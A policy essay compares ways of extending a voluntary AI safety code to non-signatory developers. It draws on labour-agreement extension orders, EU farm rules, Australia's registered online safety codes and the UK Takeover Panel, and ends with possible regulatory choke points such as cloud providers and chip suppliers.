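The text of the Act supports a narrower reading, which seems the better one. Articles 53 and 55 let providers use alternative means of compliance and make no exception for a code with general validity. The preamble also refers to providers that "choose not to rely on" codes or standards. An implementing act can only put existing duties into effect, so the Commission could not use one to impose measures that go beyond the Act. On this reading, general validity would mostly help signatories, because the Commission could hardly fine a company for following a code the Commission had formally approved.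 A non-signatory would remain free to use other methods, though it might find it harder to persuade the AI Office that they were adequate.

So far, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have only confirmed that the code is an adequate voluntary tool.

Another power in Article 56 could bind non-signatories more firmly. If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office judges a code inadequate, the Commission may adopt common rules for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55. These rules would apply to every provider, because every provider has the underlying duties. The Commission published the code three weeks before the deadline and then confirmed that it was adequate, so it cannot use this power unless the AI Office later finds the code inadequate. That finding would also take away the signatories' easy way of showing that they comply. The Commission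 has no clear power to impose an adequate code on the companies that refused to sign it.

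## Orders that extend an agreement to the whole industry

In several European countries, when employers and unions in an industry agree on pay, the labour minister can issue an extension order that binds every employer in that industry to the agreement. The European Commission has no such power to extend its AI code to companies that did not sign it.

### From private agreement to public order

Suppose, with invented figures, that an association of Dutch cleaning companies agrees with the unions to pay at least €18 an hour. The agreement binds only the association's members. A company that isn't a member can pay €16, offer customers lower prices and win contracts from the members.

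The association and the unions then ask the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment to extend the agreement. The ministry checks that the terms are lawful and works out how much of the industry the applicants represent. It publishes the application, and anyone affected has three weeks to object. If the minister approves the extension, the outsider has to pay €18 from the date of the order, and its workers can sue if it doesn't.

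The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, recommended the same basic conditions in 1951. The signatories should be "sufficiently representative", and the employers and workers that the order would bind should have a chance to comment first.

In a 2019 study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Cazes, Garnero and colleagues describe why governments use these orders. An extension stops companies from undercutting the signatories on pay and conditions. It saves small firms the cost of negotiating for themselves and can spread good practice in training, health and safety. It also protects joint funds, such as training schemes, from companies that would benefit without contributing.

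An extension order would also solve the free-rider problem in the example of five developers. If three of them adopt the safety step, each outsider gains 12, but if an order binds all five, each developer gains 10. The outsiders have a reason to object because the order would leave each of them 2 worse off.

The signatories can also agree that the code takes effect only if the government extends it. Then no developer has to bear the cost of the code while a competitor stays out. A developer also gains nothing by staying out if enough others sign, because the order will bind it anyway.

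### How much of the industry has to agree

The representativeness threshold is the share of an industry that must already be party to an agreement before the state may extend it. Countries differ in how high they set it and what they count.

Dutch law has required an "important majority" for such an order since 1937. The ministry divides the number of employees at companies that are party to the agreement by the number of employees the order would cover. A share of 60% is normally enough. A share between 55% and 60% is enough unless support is very uneven, and the ministry rarely accepts less than 55%.

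Most Dutch industries can meet this standard, since the OECD puts the coverage of employers' associations at 80% to 90%. Eurofound's *Working life country profile for The Netherlands* estimates that collective agreements cover about 73% of workers and that extension orders account for only seven percentage points of this. The orders therefore mostly cover the remaining companies in industries that have already organised themselves. Extending agreements is harder in newer industries, where the employers' organisation AWVN sees support for them eroding most, according to Dutch News' *Dutch CAO system is under pressure, warns employer body* (2025).

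Switzerland normally extends an agreement only if more than half of the industry's employers and more than half of its workers are party to it, and those employers employ more than half of all the workers. The government can waive the requirement that more than half of workers be party to the agreement where unions find it especially hard to recruit. Most countries check the threshold only when the parties sign the agreement or the government extends it, but in Switzerland an extension has to end if support falls below half, as Cazes and colleagues explain.

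Until 2014, the German labour ministry could extend an agreement only if the employers bound by it employed at least half of the workers in its field. Fewer and fewer agreements met that condition as employers left their associations, and legislators dropped it. The ministry can now extend an agreement if doing so is in the public interest, for example because the agreement already has a predominant influence on working conditions in the industry. A committee of three employers' and three union representatives must also consent, so the national employers' organisations can still block an extension.

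Portugal has changed its rules for extending agreements several times. Before 2011 the government extended almost every agreement, although only about a quarter of companies belonged to an employers' association. A new government stopped this in June 2011, during the country's financial crisis, and a 2012 reform allowed extensions only if the signatory association's members employed at least half of the industry's workers. Few associations could meet this requirement. In 2014 the government added an easier alternative, which was that small and medium-sized companies make up more than 30% of the association's members. It dropped both thresholds in 2017.

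| Country | What the state counts | Share required |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Workers employed by the signatory companies | Usually 60%; 55% at the least in most cases |
| Switzerland | Employers, workers, and workers employed by the signatory employers | More than half of each, for as long as the extension lasts |
| Germany until 2014 | Workers employed by the signatory companies | 50%, and a public interest in extension |
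| Germany since 2014 | Nothing fixed | None; the extension must be in the public interest |
| Portugal, 2012 to 2014 | Workers employed by the association's members | 50% |
| Portugal since 2017 | Nothing | None |

### Five developers and their computing power

Frontier developers employ few people for their size, so the number of workers would be a poor measure of how much of the industry an AI safety code's signatories represent. A legislature that wanted to extend the code would have to choose another measure, and its choice could decide which companies write the rules for the others.

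Suppose five developers, A to E, hold 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the computing power used to train frontier models. The two largest want one code and the three smallest want another.

| | A and B | C, D and E |
|---|---|---|
| Share of companies | 40% | 60% |
| Share of training compute | 55% | 45% |
| If the law requires more than half of companies | Cannot extend their code | Can bind A and B |
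| If the law requires more than half of compute | Can bind C, D and E | Cannot extend their code |
| If the law requires both | Cannot extend their code | Cannot extend their code |

C, D and E could agree on a code whose strict duties start at a model size just above their own. A and B could agree on one that requires every developer to keep a large security team, which A and B already have but their rivals would struggle to afford. Each group could defend its code as a safety measure.

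Requiring both majorities, as Switzerland does, forces the two largest developers and the other three to negotiate. A code would need the support of at least three companies that together have more than half of the compute. Eight of the ten groups of three meet this test. The exceptions are C, D and E, with 45%, and B, D and E, with exactly 50%. Every successful code therefore has the support of at least one of the two largest developers and at least one of the others.

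Compute is also hard to count. Developers treat their figures as trade secrets, so a ministry would need the power to inspect them. Shares can change quickly too. If C doubled its compute, A and B's combined share would fall from 55% to 46%, and their extended code would lapse under the Swiss rule.

The result also depends on which companies the ministry counts. If it includes ten smaller developers that together hold a tenth of the new total compute, A and B's share falls to 49.5% and they can no longer extend their code, while C, D and E are three of fifteen companies. *The State of Collective Bargaining in South Africa* (2007) describes a similar real case. A building industry council in the Cape improved its finances and registered many more firms, but the employers' associations and unions recruited few of these firms and their workers as members. The council became less representative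 as its register grew, and the government refused to extend its agreement.

None of these measures accounts for risk. Agreement among developers with 90% of the compute may give a code legitimacy, but the developers with the other 10% can matter just as much for misuse. Meeting a threshold can show that enough of the industry accepts a rule, but the ministry still has to judge whether the rule protects the public.

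### Farm rules that bind non-members

The EU lets its member states extend rules of conduct in agriculture, which makes the farm system a closer model for a safety code than wage agreements. The main law on farm markets is *Regulation (EU) No 1308/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013). Under Article 164, producer organisations, and organisations that bring producers together with processors or traders, can ask their government to make some of their rules binding for a limited time on non-members in the same area and trade.

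For its agreement to be extended, a producer organisation must account for more than half of the producers and at least two thirds of production by volume (60% for fruit and vegetables). If the same test applied to the five developers, only two groups of three would pass, both including A and B. Any four developers would pass, so neither A nor B could block a code that all the others supported.

The law also limits the rules to certain subjects, such as production standards stricter than the law requires, environmental protection, food safety and animal health. The rules must not harm other operators. Under the current Article 210(4) (EUR-Lex, 2026), they also may not fix prices or quotas, divide up the EU market, or eliminate competition for a substantial proportion of the products.

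A similar law for AI could allow developers to extend rules on outside testing, incident reporting and the protection of model weights to the whole industry. A ban on quotas would probably stop them from extending an agreement to slow AI development by capping each company's compute. Legislators who wanted to allow such agreements would have to say so in the law, which would be better than leaving companies to guess whether they are legal.

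Under Article 165, a government can also charge outsiders all or part of the members' fees if the outsiders benefit from the scheme's activities, but only to cover the direct costs. Two French poultry companies argued that a levy of this kind on turkeys was illegal state aid, but they lost at the EU's Court of Justice in 2013. An AI code could use such a levy to make non-signatories help pay for shared evaluators.

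Farm law also protects growers who use minority methods. *Producer Organisations* (2018), part of the detailed rules on fruit and vegetables, prevents an organisation from imposing its rules on organic growers unless at least half of the organic growers in the area have agreed. Developers of open-weight models might deserve similar protection, since a code written by companies that keep their weights private could easily contain rules that an open developer cannot follow. But open developers could also use this protection to veto safeguards that their models need, so legislators would have to limit it to rules that have little to do with misuse.

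### Australia's registered codes

Australia already applies a version of this method to technology companies, and its codes now cover some AI products. The government asks an industry to write a code, and once the regulator registers it, the code applies to every company in its section of the industry. The result is similar to that of a European extension order, but the process differs because the government requests the code.

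The Online Safety Act 2021 divides the online industry into eight sections, such as social media, search engines and app stores (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021). The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, asks an association that represents a section to write a code and gives it at least 120 days. The association must publish a draft, accept comments from the public and from companies in the section for at least 30 days, and consider them. The Commissioner may then register the code if it provides "appropriate community safeguards" on matters that concern the public.

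The Act only requires the Commissioner to be satisfied, without any percentage threshold, that the association represents the section of the industry. If no association does, the Commissioner can invite the companies to form one and wait at least 60 days.

When a company breaks a registered code, the Commissioner can order it to comply, and a court can fine it if it ignores the order. According to eSafety, the Commissioner's office, the maximum fine is now A$49.5 million. The law also applies to foreign companies that provide services to people in Australia.

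The industry writes its code knowing that the regulator may set a stricter standard. The Commissioner can set a standard if an association misses its deadline or submits an inadequate draft. The Commissioner can also do so if a code that has been in force for at least 180 days proves deficient and the association does not fix it. A standard overrides any code that conflicts with it.

The Commissioner has used this power. Baker McKenzie (2023) reported that in June 2023 she registered five codes on the most harmful material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist content, and announced that she would write standards for two other sections of the industry. She chose to write standards for messaging and gaming services, and for websites, apps and file storage, because the codes proposed for them did not do enough to detect known child abuse material. She also sent back the search engine code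 because it did not deal with generative AI, which Microsoft and Google were adding to their search engines, and registered a revised version that September.

The second group of codes concerns children's access to pornography and other harmful content. The associations submitted drafts in early 2025. In April the Commissioner told them that none was good enough and, according to eSafety, gave them until 20 May to submit final versions. She registered three codes soon afterwards and six more in September. The September codes cover AI companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner and can hold sexually explicit conversations with children. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* mentions allegations that some have encouraged suicidal thoughts and disordered eating.

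Since March 2026, generative AI services, including companion chatbots, have had to take meaningful steps to keep age-inappropriate material away from children, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*. A startup that runs a companion chatbot has to comply even if it belongs to none of the associations that wrote the codes. The chatbot rules have been in force for nine months, which is too short to judge what they have achieved.

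The process is slow for AI, because frontier developers release several generations of models in the time it takes. eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety* shows that the Commissioner first asked for codes in April 2022. The first codes took effect 20 months later, and the two standards took effect after 32 months. The second group of codes also took about 20 months. However, the Commissioner did not need a new law for each code. The requirement to use associations was also only one cause of the delay, since she granted several extensions at the industry's request.

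Parliament can strike down the Commissioner's own standards, but the industry codes do not go before it. This seems backwards, because a steering group of industry associations representing companies such as Google, Microsoft and Yahoo wrote the codes. Nottingham (2022), in *A Safer, More Centralised Australian Internet*, worried that the codes would concentrate the internet further. A similar law for AI could require the regulator to publish objections from companies outside the association and explain why it accepted or rejected each one.

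### What extension orders did to jobs

The best evidence on whether extension orders hurt companies that did not sign comes from wage agreements. In South Africa, employers and unions negotiate in bargaining councils, and the labour minister can extend their agreements to non-members. Many councils cover only certain districts, so *High Unemployment Yet Few Small Firms* (Magruder 2012) compares the same industry in neighbouring districts inside and outside a council's area. These districts should be alike in most other ways, so a sudden difference at the boundary probably comes from the agreement.

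Industries covered by an agreement had 8% to 13% fewer jobs, and small firms accounted for most of the loss. The jobs did not simply move outside the agreement's coverage. Large unionised companies had negotiated wages that they could afford but many small companies apparently could not.

Portugal's sudden halt to extensions in 2011 provided another test. Extensions normally took about six months to process, so agreements signed before late January 2011 got one, while those signed between 1 March and the new government's arrival in June did not get one within a year. Employers and unions could not have foreseen this, so industries that signed just before and just after the cut-off make a useful comparison. *No Extension without Representation* (Hijzen and Martins 2020, first circulated in 2016) makes this comparison using 31 agreements.

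Extensions reduced employment growth between October 2010 and October 2011 by roughly five to ten percentage points. In the researchers' preferred estimates, most of the reduction occurred at companies outside the employers' associations. Back pay was part of the reason, because these companies had to pay the higher wages from the date of the original agreement and could suddenly owe six months of arrears during a recession. The arrears account for about 40% of the effect on these companies in one estimate and all of it in another.

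The result has several caveats. The number of agreements is small, and the companies on either side of the cut-off differed in size and exports, so the researchers had to adjust for those differences. Some versions of the estimate are not statistically significant. Martins also helped design the policy as Portugal's secretary of state for employment.

Hijzen and Martins expected extensions to do less harm where the signatories represented more of the industry, but found no clear evidence of this. Too few agreements in their sample had majority support for a good test. Small members may also have had little influence in associations that market leaders dominated, so a 50% threshold might not help them much.

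An earlier paper by Martins found that extensions in Portugal cut an industry's employment by about 2% within four months, but a Dutch study from 2002 found little effect. Dutch associations represent far more of their industries than Portuguese ones, which may explain the difference, but no study has tested this directly.

An extension order also needs enforcement. *Employment effects of bargaining council decisions* (Flowerday, Rankin and Schöer, 2017) found that the average South African worker covered by these agreements earned 42% less than the agreed minimum, yet the agreements still appeared to reduce employment. Similarly, under a badly enforced AI code, careless developers could ignore the tests while careful ones paid for them.

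### From wages to safety tests

These studies measure how much extension harms outsiders, but not how much good a safety rule would do. A wage floor mainly benefits workers who keep their jobs, so jobs lost elsewhere directly offset that benefit. Testing a frontier model benefits everyone whom an accident or attack might harm. A safety rule could therefore be good even if it eliminated 10% of jobs at small developers, or useless even if it eliminated none.

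A safety code could also put small developers at a greater disadvantage than a wage agreement would. The cost of a higher wage grows with the number of workers, but testing a model, like the yearly audit in the earlier example, costs roughly the same whatever the developer's size. On the other hand, very few companies train frontier models, so a ministry could hear all of them individually, which it could never do with a country's builders or clothing workshops.

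A bigger difference is that wage agreements are negotiated between employers, who want lower wages, and unions, which want higher ones. When developers write a safety code, no one represents the people at risk. The developers may choose rules that require little of any of them, or rules that mainly burden a rival. The state would have to take the union's role, as Australia's Commissioner did when she rejected weak drafts. A European labour minister usually just accepts or refuses the agreement.

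The lesson about timing applies more directly. Developers that have already trained a model cannot easily run the tests that the code required during training. An order should therefore apply in full to models whose training starts after it is published, and place fewer duties on models already on sale.

### Protecting smaller rivals

The wage studies support the charge that large companies can use an extension to hurt smaller ones. In *Job Destruction in the South African Clothing Industry*, Nattrass and Seekings accuse an alliance of unions, the state and some companies of using extensions to destroy jobs at low-wage factories. In 2013 several small factories in the town of Newcastle persuaded a court to set aside the minister's extension of the clothing agreement. This is a form of the capture argument, but it is especially strong here because the companies that benefit also write the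 text.

The main protection for individual companies is a dispensation, which excuses a company from all or part of an extended agreement. Suppose the safety step costs the smallest of the five developers 25 instead of 10. If the order binds all five, the four larger ones gain 10 each and the smallest loses 5, so it would have been better off without any code. If the smallest receives a dispensation, the larger ones gain 6 each and it gains 16. The group gains 40 with the dispensation and 35 without it, because the smallest developer's step costs 25 and brings the five developers a combined benefit of only 20.

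That calculation works for accidents but not for misuse. A developer of a dangerous model should therefore get a dispensation only if it has another method that protects the public equally well. The Dutch system comes close to this, since a company normally needs its own agreement with an independent union and must show that it differs in important ways from the rest of the industry.

But dispensations can be hard to get. Cazes and colleagues report that Dutch companies made 191 requests between 2007 and 2015, of which the ministry granted 58. *Klacht over weigering dispensatieverlening door ILO afgewezen* ("ILO rejects complaint about refusal of dispensations") describes a complaint from December 2018 that the ministry had in practice stopped granting them on their merits. An AI regulator would need a deadline for its decisions, because making a developer wait a year for an answer is in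 effect a refusal.

Some countries adapt the rules to company size instead of excusing companies one by one. The Dutch metal industry has separate agreements for companies with at least 35 employees and for smaller ones. Since 2017, France has extended industry agreements only if they distinguish between large and small companies. Switzerland once exempted companies with annual sales below 1.2 million francs. An AI code could base a developer's duties on what its model can do, so that small developers would have few duties if their models were weak but all of them if their models were dangerous.

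A public-interest test lets the government refuse to extend an agreement that meets the threshold but would harm others. In 2017, the French government gained the power to block an extension that might damage competition. In Germany, the test instead allows the ministry to extend an agreement that lacks majority support. Governments seldom use the test to block extensions. Dutch politicians often invoke the public interest when they want to limit extensions, but ministers have been reluctant to interfere with what employers and unions agreed. For AI, a government could reduce this reluctance by stating its criteria before the developers negotiate. For instance, it could announce that it will refuse any rule that names a particular supplier or that a competent new company could not meet within a year.

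Expiry dates limit the damage from a bad order. Dutch orders last at most two years, or five for joint funds, according to Eurofound. In EU fisheries, *Regulation (EU) No 1379/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires extensions of producer organisations' rules to last between 60 days and 12 months. Short orders suit a field where testing methods change every few months, but developers need time to hire evaluators and the state needs time to consult. With a 12-month limit, a code that took 20 months to write would be in force for less time than it took to draft. Two years, with an earlier review after a serious accident, seems a reasonable compromise.

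Any American version would have to be quite different from the industry codes of 1933 to 1935, which the Supreme Court struck down. The signatories of an agreement would also first have to settle on specific measures, such as the length of an outside test, which so far they have mostly left to each firm. An order that applied the White House accord to Microsoft and Amazon would give them only the same general duties its six signatories have. Extending the Seoul commitments to DeepSeek and Alibaba would oblige them to publish safety frameworks, but each would still set its own thresholds.

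## The UK Takeover Panel: a private code given statutory backing

The Panel on Takeovers and Mergers, a private body, had policed bids for British companies for 38 years without a statute of its own when Parliament gave it legal powers in 2006. Parliament let the Panel go on writing its own rules, whereas an extension order gives legal force to one agreement for a limited time.

### A City committee without legal powers

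With the Bank of England's encouragement, banks, investors and the stock exchange in the City of London, Britain's financial district, drew up a code for takeovers in 1968. They set up the Panel that March to interpret it. The Takeover Code is meant to make bidders treat a company's shareholders fairly and equally. Rule 9, added later, requires anyone who gains 30% of a company's votes to offer to buy everybody else's shares, normally at the highest price the bidder paid in the previous year. Without this rule, a bidder could pay a few large shareholders well for control and leave the small ones with an owner they did not choose.

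The Panel began badly. In August 1968, the Governor of the Bank of England complained to the chairman of the Issuing Houses Association, which represented the merchant banks that advised on bids, that firms were questioning the Panel's rulings and sometimes its authority. In his letter (Bank of England, *Take-overs and mergers*, 1968), he asked for effective sanctions and warned that the government would consider statutory control if the arrangements failed. According to Hansard (1968), MPs asked in November for a securities commission on the American model, but the minister preferred to strengthen the Panel.

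The Takeover Panel's *The City Code on Take-overs and Mergers* (1969) describes the sanctions introduced in April 1969. The Panel could censure an offender in private or in public. The Stock Exchange would accept a finding by the Panel as proof of a breach and could then suspend or expel the offending member. The Issuing Houses Association would also be able to expel members, although an expelled bank could lawfully stay in business. If a securities dealer needed a government licence, the Panel could ask the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible, to consider revoking it.

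Firms also had commercial reasons to obey. The same banks and brokers worked on one bid after another, so a bank that defied the Panel would probably need a favourable ruling from it within months. Firms also preferred a committee of people they knew to the statutory regulator that the Governor had hinted at.

### Cold-shouldering, step by step

The Panel's most severe sanction is "cold-shouldering", which deprives an offender of the professional help needed for a bid. The Panel's staff, known as the Executive, first bring a disciplinary case before the Panel's Hearings Committee. If the committee concludes that the offender is unlikely to follow the Code in future, it publishes the offender's name and the length of the sanction.

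The next step depends on a public regulator, the FCA. Under its *MAR 4.3 Support of the Takeover Panel's Functions* (2013), a regulated firm must not act for anyone in a takeover if it has reasonable grounds to believe the person is unlikely to comply with the Code. If the Panel has published the person's name, the FCA expects firms to treat that as sufficient grounds. A bank that helps the person anyway risks FCA enforcement against itself and its staff.

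A bidder needs these firms because the Code requires a bank or financial adviser to confirm that the money for a cash offer is available, and a responsible firm will not confirm this for someone it is forbidden to serve. The offender therefore loses access to the takeover market, even without having agreed to the Code or belonging to any City association.

The ban is narrow. A cold-shouldered person can still have a bank account, buy investments unconnected with takeovers and hire a lawyer for court proceedings. The Panel also uses it rarely. BNN Bloomberg's *Takeover Panel Bans 10 From London Mergers in Rare Cold Shoulder* (2024) reports that eight people had received the sanction in the 56 years before July 2024.

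### The Datafin judgment

In 1986 Norton Opax and Datafin were bidding for the printing company McCorquodale. The Kuwait Investment Office, a large investor, bought McCorquodale shares for slightly more than Datafin was offering and pledged them to Norton Opax. It stood to earn about £350,000 in underwriting fees if Norton Opax won and £35,000 if it lost. Datafin complained that Norton Opax and the Kuwait Investment Office were secretly working together, which would have broken the Code. The Panel found that they were not, and Datafin asked the courts to overturn the decision.

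In *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987), the Panel argued before the Court of Appeal that the courts had no jurisdiction over it because its power did not come from a statute or the Crown. Sir John Donaldson agreed that the Panel, which had no statutory powers and no contract with the companies it regulated, appeared to work "without visible means of legal support". But he found plenty of indirect support, including the Stock Exchange's disciplinary rules and the government's licensing powers. He also distinguished people who regulate only themselves from a group that uses its collective power to force "themselves and others" to follow its code. The Panel was the second kind, and its rulings bound every bidder, including those that did not belong to a body represented on it.

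The court therefore held that judges could review the Panel's decisions for unlawfulness, irrationality or unfair procedure, but it rejected Datafin's complaint because it found none of these. Donaldson also wanted to stop bidders from using lawsuits to delay their rivals, so he expected courts to let a bid proceed and correct any error afterwards, usually with a declaration to guide the Panel in future cases.

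The Datafin ruling gave non-signatories a protection that the Code's drafters had not offered. British courts can review the decisions of a private body that regulates outsiders in practice, even if no law created it.

### What Parliament changed in 2006

The EU's Takeovers Directive of 2004 required every member state to have a takeover authority with a legal basis. The British government and the Panel had at first opposed the plan, mainly because they feared that bidders would start suing each other during bids, as they do in the United States. The final text let member states limit access to the courts.

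Parliament did so in Part 28 of the *Companies Act 2006*:

| | Before 2006 | Under Part 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The Panel wrote the Code | The Panel still writes the Code, which now has legal force and must give effect to general principles in the law |
| Evidence | The Panel relied on cooperation and on firms' duties to their regulators | The Panel can require documents and information that it reasonably needs |
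| Compensation | The Panel could demand it but not enforce it | The Panel can order it for breaches of rules that require payment, such as Rule 9 |
| Defiance of a ruling | Censure, or action by other bodies | The Panel can also ask a court to enforce the ruling (section 955) |
| Appeals | A committee of the Panel | The Hearings Committee, then an independent Takeover Appeal Board |

Under section 955, only the Panel can ask for such an order. Section 956 prevents shareholders and rival bidders from suing for damages over a breach of the Code, and a breach does not void a share purchase. Judicial review remains available. The Act also separates powers that the Panel had combined, by barring people who have served on its rule-making committee from hearing disciplinary cases or appeals.

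The Panel kept its staff, its existing sanctions and considerable control over its own membership when its code gained statutory backing. Mukwiri's *The Myth of Tactical Litigation in UK Takeovers* argues that the feared litigation culture is unlikely to develop, and so far the courts have kept to the restraint of *Datafin*.

### Dave King and Rangers

The Takeover Panel did not need section 955 for a decade. Its *Panel Statement 2019/16* (2019) describes the first case in which it did. At the end of 2014, Dave King, a businessman in South Africa, and three other supporters of the Glasgow football club Rangers were buying the club's shares. One of them, George Letham, warned King by email that they would have to make an offer to all shareholders if their combined holding reached 30%. King still took the group's holding to 34.05%.

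When the Panel's staff telephoned in January 2015, King denied discussing the purchases with Letham beforehand. He later told them he had deleted his emails and could not recover them. The Panel got the emails from Cantor Fitzgerald, the brokers who had bought the shares for him, and the committee thought the Panel might never have proved its case without them.

In June 2016 the Executive ordered King to offer 20p a share. He lost two appeals, ignored an April 2017 deadline, and became the first person the Panel took to court to enforce a ruling. King argued that the shares belonged to an offshore company owned by a family trust, and that he could not access the money. The Court of Session in Edinburgh ruled against him in December 2017 and again on appeal in February 2018. According to Oxford Law Blogs' *Enforcing the Takeover Panel's Decisions* (2018), the appeal judges held that section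 955 exists to enforce the Panel's rulings and does not give the losing side another appeal.

King still did not publish a valid offer until January 2019, after the Panel had begun proceedings for contempt of court. The group's shares and the acceptances came to 47.12% of the company, short of the 50% the offer needed, so the offer lapsed and King did not have to buy the shares of those who had accepted. In October 2019 the Hearings Committee cold-shouldered him for four years.

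King answered that the ruling had no effect on his business. He had used his own money for a single purchase and planned no other takeover, so he had little need for London's banks. Liptrap and Christie (2019), in *Disciplining Outsiders in UK Takeover Transactions*, suggest that he may have spent about £1 million on litigation to avoid an £11 million purchase. They would have preferred the Panel to freeze the group's voting rights and threaten to make it sell shares. The committee found no clear evidence that the delay had seriously harmed other shareholders, because Rangers shares had mostly traded above 20p.

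The Panel's second court case took even longer. Directors of MWB, a property and hotel group, had secretly gained control of the company by 2010 without making an offer. A shareholder complained in December 2011, but the Panel's staff did not bring proceedings until December 2022. The Takeover Panel's *Panel Statement 2024/17* (2024) announced compensation of 40p a share and the cold-shouldering of the ten people responsible. In November 2024 Briggs (2024), a High Court judge, ordered three of them to pay £44.8 million, including interest. Two were already bankrupt and the third said he could not pay.

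### The Code since 2025

The Panel has continued to revise its rules without waiting for Parliament. In February 2025 it narrowed the Code to companies registered in the UK, the Channel Islands or the Isle of Man whose shares trade on a market there or did so in the previous two years. The Code had previously covered many unlisted companies as well. Companies that lost its protection were given a transition period.

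Further changes took effect in February 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Public M&A Monthly Activity Update February 2026* (2026) includes new provisions on share buybacks, disclosures when a company first lists, and companies whose founders hold shares with extra votes. In July the Panel proposed to widen its rules on reverse takeovers, in which a company pays for a purchase with so many new shares that its existing shareholders could end up owning less than half of the company. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Public M&A Monthly Activity Update July 2026* (2026), the rules would apply even if the Code did not cover the company being bought.

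Formal disputes are still rare. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Takeover Panel Hearings Committee chair rejects appeal against Panel Executive ruling*, the full Hearings Committee did not meet in the Panel's 2024/25 financial year. In September 2025 its chair rejected an appeal against a ruling that the American investment firm Third Point did not have to make an offer for an investment company it managed.

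### Whether the statute mattered only at the edges

Supporters of self-regulation can point out that the Panel worked for nearly four decades before Parliament acted. In 1987, for example, it ruled that the brewer Guinness had broken the Code when it bought the whisky company Distillers in 1986. In 1989 it required Guinness to compensate former Distillers shareholders, and Guinness paid them about £85 million, although the Panel had no legal power to force it to. After the 2006 Act, the Panel went another decade before it asked a court for help, and it has done so in only two cases. These supporters can argue that almost everyone follows a code that their own profession respects, and that the state is needed only for a few people like King.

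The Panel relied on the state from its second year, when the Board of Trade agreed to consider its reports in deciding whether to revoke dealers' licences. Under the Prevention of Fraud (Investments) Act 1958, a bidder needed a minister's permission to send an offer to shareholders unless a licensed or otherwise authorised dealer handled it. In 1983 the trade ministry said it would give this permission in bids for public companies only in exceptional cases, because dealers would make sure that bidders followed the Code. An outsider who wanted to buy a public company therefore generally had to go through firms that could lose the right to deal for ignoring the Panel.

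The evidence favours this second explanation. Licensing law had already made the Code hard to avoid before Part 28 dealt with the exceptions. The Panel's supporters are right about who should write the rules, since Parliament did not have to draft or update a takeover code. But for frontier AI, a law that only recognised a private code would do much less than British law did in 2006, because there is no licensing system to support it.

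### Looking for a choke point in AI

An AI version of cold-shouldering would need companies that a developer cannot do without and that a government can easily regulate. Suppose a private AI panel requires four weeks of outside testing and names a developer that released a model after only one week. The law would then bar cloud companies from renting computing power to that developer for training or running large models until the panel removed its name. As in the City, the ban would be narrow, so a cloud company could still host the developer's payroll system.

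A legal duty would remove both the free-rider problem among suppliers and the antitrust risk of a joint refusal. But each candidate has gaps:

| Choke point | What a refusal could stop | Who could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Training and running models on rented chips | Developers with their own data centres, such as Google, Meta and xAI; foreign developers with providers at home |
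| Chip suppliers | Purchases of new chips | Developers that already own enough chips, for as long as those remain competitive |
| App stores | New downloads of a phone app | Developers that sell through a website or directly to businesses |
| Sites that host open-weight models | Easy downloads of the weights | Anyone who posts the files somewhere else |

Cloud providers could act fastest, because they can switch off a service. But a ban would do the most harm to developers that rent much of their computing power, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the least to companies with their own data centres, which are in the same position as King with his own money. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed nearly every safety code. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models themselves, so other developers would have good reason to distrust a ban that let these competitors judge their conduct. Cloud providers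 should therefore only have to check a published list.

Chips are harder to replace. Even Google relies on outside manufacturers, chiefly the Taiwanese company TSMC, to make the chips it designs. The United States already requires licences to export advanced chips to some countries, which gives it leverage over foreign buyers. But a refusal to sell takes effect slowly, because a developer can keep using the chips it has.

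App stores would be the weakest choke point, as Italy's action against DeepSeek showed. No combination of these companies could recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a panel would have to act before release.

None of these suppliers needs a general licence that a regulator could revoke, as the FCA can revoke a bank's, so a legislature would have to impose the duty on them directly and set fines for breaking it. It could also require them to keep records and hand them over on request. Cantor Fitzgerald's emails proved the case against King, and a cloud company's records could show whether a developer had trained a larger model than it admitted.

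### Repeat players, quick answers and trust

The leading AI developers are at least as small a group as the City's merchant banks, and they release new models several times a year. A developer that expects to need a panel's approval again in three months has reason to be honest with it. But the City's advisers were the ones who dealt with the Panel regularly, and they restrained clients that might bid only once. AI developers usually release models without such an adviser. A company that plans to publish the weights of only one powerful model would have little to lose from a bad relationship with the panel.

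The Takeover Panel's speed would be harder for an AI panel to copy. The Takeover Panel can settle most questions during a bid because they concern prices, dates and disclosures. The Code also obliges bidders to consult it whenever they are in doubt, rather than rely on their own lawyers' opinion. An AI panel could answer some questions as quickly, such as whether an updated model is different enough to need new outside tests, but it could not decide in an afternoon whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

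Even the Takeover Panel is slow when someone hides the facts or fights every ruling. King resisted it for four years, which would cover several generations of AI models. An AI panel would therefore need the power to stop a release while it investigated, as the Companies Act allows the Takeover Panel to restrain conduct before deciding whether it breaks the rules. The AI panel would also need a short deadline for its decision, so that a wrongly accused developer did not lose its market in the meantime.

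No AI body has comparable authority yet. The Frontier Model Forum, an association that leading developers founded in 2023, shares safety research but does not judge its members. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but it is part of the government and developers cooperate voluntarily. METR has technical credibility and investigated the Hugging Face attack, but it cannot order a company to do anything.

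The Takeover Panel's membership helps explain why people came to trust it. By the time of Datafin, insurers, pension funds and investment trusts appointed members alongside the banks, and the Bank of England appointed the chairman. The investors whom the Code protected therefore helped to apply it. To reproduce this, an AI panel would need members who speak for the people at risk, perhaps from public health, cybersecurity and consumer groups, and a chair whom AI developers did not choose.

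A law backing an AI panel would also need to change Parliament's rule against private lawsuits. Shareholders have some remedy without suing, because the Takeover Panel can order a bidder to pay them the price they should have received. People injured in an AI disaster would have no such fixed sum to claim, so the law should leave their right to sue intact.

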